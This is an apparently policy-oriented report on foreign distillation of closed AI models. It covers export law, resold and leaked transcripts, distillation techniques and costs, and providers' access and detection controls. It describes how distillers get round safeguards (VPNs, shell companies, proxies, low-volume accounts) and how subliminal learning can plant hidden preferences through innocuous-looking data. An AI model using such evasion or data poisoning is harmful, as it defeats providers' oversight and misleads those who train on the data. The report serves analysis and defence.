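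A model's weights are the closer counterpart to PGP's source code. Anthropic has not published Claude's weights, and nobody could carry them out as a book. Kimi K3's weights, written as two characters per byte with 3,000 characters to a page, would fill about a billion pages, or some two million volumes the size of PGP's. Printing them is unnecessary because Moonshot put them online. The PGP precedent fits open-weight models well, apart from the cost of the machines to run them, but it is little guide to whether a company can guard weights it has never released.

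Foreign programmers in the 1990s could also write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics, whereas rivals need some months to catch up with a leading closed model. Delay can also make a model's answer harmless, as with a list of software flaws that the maker has since fixed. PGP was just as useful a year late.

The court rulings are also easier to apply to a model's answers than to its weights. A customer who publishes a program that Claude wrote is still publishing source code that other programmers can read. Weights are a trillion-byte list of numbers, and it is harder to argue that people exchange ideas by reading them.

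### Published information in US export law

US export law still treats public information differently from private information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export rules once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough, as is placing a copy in an open library, distributing them at an open conference, or selling them through a subscription available to anyone.

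If an American posts Claude's answer on an open forum, a reader in Beijing can therefore generally use it without anyone needing an export licence. If she emails it to him privately, the exclusion applies only if the same information is already public. Even then, she would need a licence only if the answer contained technology that the rules control for China, which a translated recipe or holiday plan does not. Offering Claude by subscription probably would not count as publication, because Anthropic does not sell it to everyone.

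A public dataset of answers qualifies for the exclusion on the same terms. If its licence lets people download the data but not redistribute it, the exclusion may not apply, because the owner has restricted further dissemination.

The AI Diffusion Rule borrowed this definition for its open-weight exemption, which covered any model whose weights had been "published" in the sense of § 734.7. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the exemption and lists Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen among the model families that qualified. It describes the whole rule as largely symbolic as a result. That is fair for open models, but on paper the rule also required a licence to export closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

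The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the export rules unless it meets certain conditions, a remnant of the 1990s. Files posted online also stay under the rules if a machine tool can use them directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. This second exception follows much the same logic as Robinson's ruling on the floppy disk, since both single out text that is nearly ready to use. The government could write a similar exception for open weights, or for attack code that a model has written and anyone can run, but that exception would face a First Amendment challenge. If the government won, it could punish an American who posted such a file, but it could not recall the file.

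### Shared, public and purchased conversations

Excluded people can also receive a model's text without sending the provider a query it could refuse. Suppose an engineer in Chicago asks Claude to redesign a database and saves the answer in her company's shared folder. Colleagues in Munich and Shenzhen can open it the next morning, even though Anthropic has dealt only with a permitted customer in Illinois. The same thing happens when she publishes software containing code Claude wrote.

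Some people publish conversations with models. WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI released for research, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from users who agreed to share them. Qian (2026), who has studied the Chinese market in access to American models, found several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

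Conversations with AI models are also for sale. A proxy reseller can keep everything that goes through it. For a programming job, the record may include the question, the surrounding code, Claude's attempts and the version that finally worked. This can be better training material than a list of answers, because a user has supplied a real problem and tested the solution.

According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. She adds that nobody has verified whether resellers systematically sell them, or to whom. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) states as fact that resellers sell records to Chinese model makers, but it is summarising Qian's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic reported in September that Chinese laboratories buy transcripts from resellers,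 including proxy operators who often save conversations without their users' knowledge. The company investigates these networks and is in a position to know, though it also wants the government to act against them. It does not say how large this trade is, so the transcripts could be a small supplement to direct collection or a large part of the supply.

Buyers of these records cannot choose the questions, and the answers may not come from the advertised model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services by the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, which found that many substituted other models. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test through the proxies, compared with almost 84% through Google's official service. A laboratory that buys such records has to spend money checking them or risk training its own model on answers from a weaker one.

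Permitted users can leak conversations without a proxy. The security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, has been copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July 2025, even when the VPN is off. Seven other extensions from the same publisher contain the same code, and together the eight have more than eight million users. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy allows it to disclose users' questions for marketing analysis.

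Koi does not report any sale to an AI laboratory. If a broker did sell such records to one, Anthropic would see only ordinary questions from customers who could all pass an identity check. Google had a better chance of stopping the collection because its extension store forbids selling user data to brokers, but it had given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge.

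## From answers to a smaller model

A laboratory that buys other people's chatbot conversations can use them for distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on answers written by another model (the teacher). Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that every AI laboratory uses the technique. Often a company distills its own model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, but anyone who can buy a model's answers can follow the same procedure. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable, since even legitimate customers can turn the answers they receive into training data.

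### The steps

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure on a small scale in *s1*. They wanted to make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, better at problems that take many steps, so they first gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources. They then sent each question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its reasoning trace and final answer.

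They then threw out failed requests, badly formatted text and every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They picked most of their final 1,000 questions from the remaining 24,496, covering 50 subjects and favouring questions on which Gemini had written the most. Training the student on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Finally, the researchers tested the student on problems outside the training set, including the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for American high-school students. Qwen solved 8 problems before the training and 15 after it, while Gemini solved 18. The student reached 17 when the researchers made it work longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped.

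A filter can also remove wrong answers. Muennighoff and colleagues left them in because they wanted examples of how to work on a problem, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. To train its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek collected several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Software can do much of this checking in mathematics and programming, but it can't check essays in the same way.

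### Copying probabilities or copying text

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% |

Developers who can see the whole teacher column can train the student to match it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the loss, which is the error that training reduces. In its simplest form, the loss is −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a word, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. In the example, the loss is 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.08 × 0.916 + 0.02 × 2.303, or about 0.74. Its minimum, 0.38, occurs when the two columns are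 identical.

Developers who have only the teacher's text must use a simpler loss, −ln *q*(*w*), where *w* is the word the teacher actually wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training on this loss makes the student more likely to write "Canberra", but the student doesn't learn whether the teacher gave a higher probability to Sydney or Melbourne.

With enough text, the second method approaches the first. If the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, the simpler loss, averaged over many answers, is also 0.74. An outsider could therefore estimate the teacher's column by asking the same question a hundred times, but would pay a hundred times as much.

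Outsiders who query a closed model normally see only the text it produces. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, list next-token probabilities among what a customer cannot see. An open-weight teacher's probabilities are available, but the teacher and student may divide text into tokens differently, and in that case their probabilities cannot be matched one to one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dealt with this by comparing only the tokens that both models shared.

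### A teacher that marks the student's work

In another variant, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Tang and colleagues describe a version in which each word's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the example, "Sydney" would score ln 0.08 − ln 0.40, or −1.61, and "Canberra" would score +0.59. Training makes low-scoring words less likely and high-scoring words more likely. This helps because it corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in a teacher's polished answers.

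This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out most closed models, but a cruder version needs only the teacher's text. DeepSeek gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and asked it whether the new answer was correct. It also had V3 compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, four times per pair, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then used 66,000 of these pairs to train another model to score answers.

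An outsider could use a closed model as a grader in the same way. A verdict can be one word, while a worked solution may take thousands of tokens. A provider that measured only the volume of text it sent would therefore underestimate how much it had helped.

### What transfers, and how much data it takes

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT gave disappointing results. Gudibande and colleagues trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on up to 150 million tokens. Their broad training set used publicly posted conversations, so they did not need to send OpenAI any queries to build it. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

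The raters were mostly responding to style. The share of answers in an authoritative tone had risen from 57% to 98%, but the facts in them were often wrong. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20% to 15% after the broad training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Another student, trained on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test, scored 27%. The researchers concluded that copying one narrow ability was feasible, but that copying everything would take an enormous dataset or a better starting model.

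Much better open-weight starting models became available over the next two years, and results improved accordingly. Muennighoff and colleagues used the 2024 AIME to compare several student reasoning models with 32 billion parameters.

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
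| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

These models are old, but the gaps between students and teachers are still informative. With R1 as the teacher, 47 times as many examples closed a little over half of the remaining gap. The comparison is rough because the two developers also trained their models differently.

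Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples were enough because Qwen's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, which the new examples merely activated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this explanation, but it discusses the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence. If this is right, 1,000 examples would do much less for a student model that lacked the underlying ability.

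The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on the full collection of about 59,000 raised the score only from 15 problems to 16, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave a score of 11. A test of 30 problems is too small to measure such differences precisely, but the result suggests that a provider could block most of a collector's requests and still barely hinder the collector if the best questions were sent first. Collectors can partly select questions in advance by checking which ones their own model gets wrong.

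The number 1,000 can also mislead, because it includes only the examples that the researchers kept. Google received about 59 times as many requests, so it had a better chance of noticing the collection than the size of the final dataset suggests.

Facts still transfer badly. *O1 Replication Journey* reports that after researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples, its ratings on two sets of general questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on a test of short factual questions barely moved, from 10.6 to 10.4, and its score on a Chinese factual test fell from 69.1 to 62.7. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with much weaker student models.

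A student model may or may not acquire its teacher's safeguards along with its style. The Shanghai student's score on one safety test fell from 92.0 to 86.5, which the researchers attribute to training data that contained no safety examples. The 2023 students, by contrast, became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. A foreign developer can thus copy a skill without the safeguards by never asking the teacher a question that would trigger them.

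### What the answers cost

DeepSeek's training set for R1, a realistic example of a large collection, contains 804,745 samples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek produced most of this text with its own models. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, an outsider buying the same amount from a closed provider would pay about $108,000.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
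|---|---|---|
| Text collected | 804,745 × 5,355 tokens | 4.31 billion tokens |
| Price of the text | 4,310 million tokens × $25 per million | About $108,000 |
| Price if the buyer discards three answers for each one kept | $108,000 × 4 | About $431,000 |
| Share of the teacher's cost, assumed to be $300 million | $431,000 ÷ $300 million | About 0.14% |

Even at four times the price per token, the answers would cost less than 1% of what the teacher cost to develop. Training on a small collection of answers costs even less. The s1 student needed about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

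The comparison leaves out the cost of training the student's starting model. DeepSeek trained R1's base on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as much text as the set in the table. A buyer can avoid that expense only because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek give their weights away.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied when distillation works better than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With limited computing power, distillation produced a better student if a teacher already existed, but ordinary training was better if the developer had to train a teacher for just one student. These results favour distillation for a foreign laboratory with access to another company's model, because that company has already paid to train the teacher.

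They also found that, past some point, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the small model cannot imitate it well enough. A laboratory that wants a small model may therefore lose little if a provider denies it access to the strongest teacher. These students were trained from scratch on the teachers' full output probabilities, so the exact thresholds do not apply to a buyer who has only the teacher's text and starts from a pretrained model like Qwen.

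### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The teacher's answers can also pass on traits that nobody asked for. In 2025, researchers found this effect with lists of numbers and named it "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher that it loved cats and then asked it only to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply containing anything else and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. None of these replies contained the word "cat", yet in some set-ups the student named the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

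The instruction to love cats also slightly changes how often the teacher produces each number. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing a biased teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their overall frequencies. In one family of small models, these random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference.

The original researchers proposed that teacher and student must share a starting model for the effect to occur. If both begin with the same weights, training the student to write the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other habits. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with cats. The first experiments supported this idea, because the effect did not appear between unrelated models.

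The 2026 results weaken that condition. Tang and colleagues compared students with controls that had learned from a teacher without the animal preference, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
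| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. The models tested were small, mostly with 160 million parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

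Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect also largely disappeared when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model while training all the weights.

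Suppose a company makes a Qwen model favour certain suppliers, has it write thousands of arithmetic exercises, and sells them abroad to someone who trains another copy of the same Qwen model on them. The second copy could pick up the preference, even though an inspector would find only arithmetic in the exercises. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that ordinary checks of training data would not catch such a signal. The risk should be smaller for a laboratory that trains Qwen on Claude's answers, because those two models have different origins. In the experiments above, models passed on preferences, such as a favourite animal or tree, so the results do not show that number lists could pass on a skill like programming.

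### Training data that crosses several borders

Chinese developers use answers from American models well beyond university experiments. In November 2026, AsiaOne carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources describe companies that build software to automate distillation and specialists who prepare the training material. The government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to copy American models.

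The Shanghai project with 10,750 examples was an early case in the review. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so a developer who wants one narrow skill may not need the newest model as a teacher. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same way.

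These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence of how much it helped, because each paper or patent describes one project and companies may not publish their most valuable work.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. Once a good answer is on a Chinese server, developers can train any number of student models on it. The American provider sees only one request, however many models are trained on the answer.

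A student model can also become a teacher. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train R1's base model on synthetic data, but noticed that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then used solutions written by R1 to train smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team in the United States switched from Gemini's traces to R1's for a later version, s1.1.

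Some influence from OpenAI's models may therefore have reached China through web pages and returned to the United States in R1's solutions, without anyone needing to query OpenAI on DeepSeek's behalf. This also makes contracts harder to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but someone who downloads a second-generation dataset may never have agreed to those terms.

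Quality can fall at each step. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student kept about 91% of R1's score on the AIME. If two more generations each lost the same proportion, the last would score about 60%, down from R1's 79.8%. Developers can slow this decline by checking answers before reusing them, at least in subjects where software can do the checking. They can also have each new model practise on problems of its own.

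### What the student still lacks

A student model that does well in a mathematics competition may do much worse than its teacher on questions about medicine, local law or old programming languages. Gudibande and colleagues argue that most of a model's knowledge comes from its original training, which may use a thousand times more text than an imitation set. To copy that breadth, a collector would have to think of questions covering all of the teacher's knowledge. Restrictions should therefore protect a model's general knowledge better than a single skill that a few thousand good questions can cover.

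The student also needs a capable base model, which a collection of answers does not supply. In the 2023 experiments, using a larger base model improved the students far more than adding imitation data did. This is less of an obstacle now that any laboratory can download a strong base model, but developing one still takes chips and data on a large scale.

Running the student model also takes computing power, especially if it has learned to reason at length. The Shanghai team's mathematics student wrote an average of 8,016 tokens for each AIME problem. One researcher can wait for a few chips to produce that much text, but a company serving millions of customers needs a data centre. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed by putting a skill into a smaller model, but chip controls still affect how many people can use it.

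Some skills come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start and 77.9% after 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitating human solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out the steps where they checked their work or changed their minds.

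A distilled student gets some of the benefit of its teacher's practice, because the training data includes the teacher's successful attempts. But *O1 Replication Journey* warns that imitation alone leaves a student bounded by its teacher's abilities. To go further, the student has to practise for itself, which takes chips and a quick way to check the results. DeepSeek had given R1 little such practice in software engineering, where each check took a long time, and reported that R1 was not much better at those tasks than the company's earlier model. A laboratory without enough computing power would face the same problem however many answers it had collected. One with plenty of chips could use foreign answers to get started and then improve its model without querying the provider again.

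## Restricting who can query a model

A provider that wants to keep a rival laboratory from using its model has to refuse it early, because closing the laboratory's accounts achieves little once it has the answers it needs. The provider can check who a customer is, where they connect from, how they pay, or who owns their company. It can also limit access to organisations it has already approved.

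### Location and payment

A provider can usually tell which country a customer is in from the numerical address of their internet connection, which roughly indicates its location. Anthropic's list of countries and regions where it offers Claude does not include China, Russia or Iran. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China too, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

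A location check requires no action from the customer, and it turns away people who would use the service only if access were easy. It doesn't stop anyone who connects through a computer in a permitted country, for example with a VPN. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes 5,380 fraudulent accounts that carried requests for Moonshot. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

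Providers can recognise some VPN connections. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) mentions reports from early October that Anthropic had blocked VPN users in Russia and other unsupported places. But many people in supported countries use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires it. It is also hard to tell a Canadian customer on a business trip to Shanghai from a local one.

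A card number identifies the issuing bank, so a provider can also refuse cards from unsupported countries. This stops a student in Moscow who has only a Russian card. It doesn't stop a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which has a local bank account, and it has no effect on free accounts. Anthropic reports that resellers open accounts with fake or stolen cards, which leaves the real cardholders to sort out the charges. The check would also block a Chinese student in London who still pays with a card from home, even though she is entitled to use the service.

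### Company ownership

Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 because companies from unsupported regions were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore and lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among companies the change could affect.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets out a new rule that excludes companies controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered there. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

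The word "indirectly" is open to interpretation. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company 42% of the software firm, which is under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the software firm through the holding company. Anthropic's emphasis on control suggests that it would exclude the firm, though the announcement gives no method for calculating indirect ownership.

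The announcement also does not explain how Anthropic checks who owns a customer. Many companies do not disclose their shareholders, and a customer can lie about its ownership. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious connection to itself and used it to resell access to American models. An engineer at a barred company can also get around an ownership rule by opening a personal account.

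The rule does bind companies that obey their contracts, which probably includes most large ones with lawyers. Some of them lose a lot as a result. A European carmaker with a Chinese parent can't use Claude for routine work such as translating its manuals, or for work that might interest a Chinese intelligence service.

### Verified identity

Anthropic sometimes requires users to prove who they are with a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a live selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, checks and stores the images. Anthropic can open the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't use them to train its models.

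When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said that the identity check was for a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, as SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports. The policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry, which is more sensitive than a password because the user cannot change it after a leak. In September Anthropic said that it could require identification from accounts that showed signs of reselling Claude or of operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

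An identity check makes accounts harder to get in bulk. Someone who could have opened thousands under invented names now needs thousands of helpers, because each account requires a different face. The money alone might not deter a large laboratory. If 24,000 people each lent their identity for $20, the total would be $480,000, or 3 cents for each of 16 million exchanges. But recruiting that many people would take time, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

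An identity check shows who opened an account, which may not be the person asking the questions. A verified user can share a password, and a business may pass questions from thousands of its own customers to the model.

Anthropic's rules list supported places, not nationalities, and a passport proves citizenship but is weak evidence of where its owner lives. In October 2026 several users told Meduza or wrote online that they had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and that Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days earlier. Others reported the same from Georgia and Armenia, while some users with Chinese passports passed the check.

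These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented on them. It may have had other grounds. In its letter to the user in Georgia, it cited a large number of signals that he had broken its usage policy. According to its help page, it may also ban an account created in an unsupported location, which could affect a Russian who signed up before emigrating. If residence is the test, a New Zealand driving licence would have been better evidence than the passport, but a recent immigrant may not have one.

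### Approved organisations

A provider using an approved list refuses everyone it has not chosen. Anthropic used one for Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI used one for the first stage of its GPT-5.6 release. The provider can talk to each organisation on the list, sign a contract with it and learn what its normal use looks like.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories tried to copy its models between February and September 2026, and that every attempt used models on general sale. It saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. But the laboratories could get very good answers from Claude Opus with much less trouble, and they might have tried harder to reach Mythos if it had been the only model worth copying.

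An access list can still include the wrong organisation, as US officials feared about the South Korean telecommunications company. Even a suitable organisation may have an employee who should not have access. These risks grow as the list gets longer, and Anthropic has announced an extension of Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Access restrictions mostly burden the people they exclude. An identity check takes an honest user a few minutes, but an approved list shuts out honest users who aren't on it, including students, small companies and volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of businesses depend on. A staged release is less of a burden, because everyone outside the first group only has to wait if a general release follows.

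### Queries through an intermediary

Each of these checks applies to whoever sends the query, who may be acting for an excluded user. The US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes several routes that Chinese developers use, including the model developers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators, proxy resellers and shared subscriptions.

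A proxy reseller takes a question from, say, a programmer in Shanghai and sends it to Anthropic from an account that appears to be in Singapore. The answer returns the same way, so Anthropic deals only with that account. Anthropic found that when it closed one such account, another took its place. The resellers also mixed laboratories' bulk requests with those of ordinary customers. SCSP, an American policy institute, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling a model. The programmer may only want help with a website, although Anthropic's regional rules exclude him even then.

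Cloud companies sell access to models alongside storage and computing power. The cloud company may sign up and bill the customer, so the model's developer depends partly on the cloud company's checks. The networks that Anthropic investigated spread their traffic across its own API and several cloud platforms, so a ban on one left the others open.

Aggregators offer many developers' models through a single account, which makes it easier for a business to compare them. According to the advisory, aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. This can be legitimate, since a customer may not want every model developer to know who it is. But a developer that receives no information about the user cannot apply its own rules on location or ownership.

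A flat monthly subscription is good value for a heavy user and even better value for several people sharing one account. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory singled out the AI company StepFun for spreading its work over a pool of employees' accounts.

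Some people have queried Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's rules are largely meant to keep out such users, but this one reached Claude without trying to get around them.

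### How ordinary each account can look

In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. Some accounts were used more heavily than others. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the accounts serving the other two laboratories averaged under 600.

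Anthropic's later disclosures allow the same calculation by day. The April to June figures for Alibaba come from SCSP's summary, and the others from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
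| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | 857 |

A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have affected only the last row, at least on average. A limit of 20 would have slowed most of Alibaba's collection, but it would also have made Claude useless to many programmers, because an AI agent can send hundreds of requests while working on one program.

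Other American companies have reported smaller or less detailed cases. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Caixin (2026) reports that OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

All the counts of Claude exchanges are Anthropic's own and exclude any it failed to detect. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025, and by February 2026 it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It then attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times its February total for three laboratories. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the access rules seem unlikely to have stopped most of these exchanges.

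### Warning signs and false alarms

The September advisory tells providers to look for unusual behaviour as well as unusual customers. CyberInsider and SecureWorld list the main warning signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A new account reaches its usage limit at once | A company has just launched a product that uses the model |
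| Activity continues day and night | An automated job checks software while the staff sleep |
| A consumer subscription carries as much traffic as a large business | One programmer is running several AI agents |
| One account connects from many network addresses | Employees share an account in breach of the rules, but for ordinary work |
| Many accounts have similar registration and payment details | A university has bought accounts for a class |
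| Thousands or millions of queries concern one subject | Researchers are testing the model's accuracy |

In *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, Paganini (2026) warns that companies with many developers could be wrongly flagged as distillers. The agencies give more weight to combinations of signs than to single ones. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers but keep access.

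False positives are a serious problem because bad accounts are so rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 24,000 are bad. Its detector flags 99% of the bad accounts and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Bad accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 24,000 | 99,976,000 |
| Flagged | 23,760 | 999,760 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 98,976,240 |

The detector flags 1,023,520 accounts, of which only 23,760 (2.3%) are bad. Banning them all would lock out about 42 innocent customers for every guilty one. Asking them all for identification would harm innocent customers less, but at five minutes each, those customers would spend about 83,000 hours in total providing it.

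The provider needs a lower false positive rate. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one innocent account in 4,200. Improving the detector's catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help. False alarms are much easier to manage with an approved list. With 300 organisations, the same 1% error rate would produce about three, which the provider could resolve by telephone.

### Linking accounts and sharing signals

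Providers can reduce false alarms by looking at groups of accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are unlikely to be innocent. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts to each other through identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

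Suppose the provider in the example checks each flagged account for links with at least 50 others. This second test confirms 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the innocent ones. That leaves 21,384 bad accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones still flagged, so 96% of the flagged accounts are bad. However, the provider misses another 2,376 bad accounts.

The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. A large software company might fail both because its programmers work through the night and their accounts share a corporate card. If the second test also wrongly flagged 2% of the innocent accounts that had failed the first, about 20,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged and the provider would be right only 52% of the time. Staff would need to review the groups before the provider closed them, but this is far more practical for a few hundred groups than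 for a million accounts.

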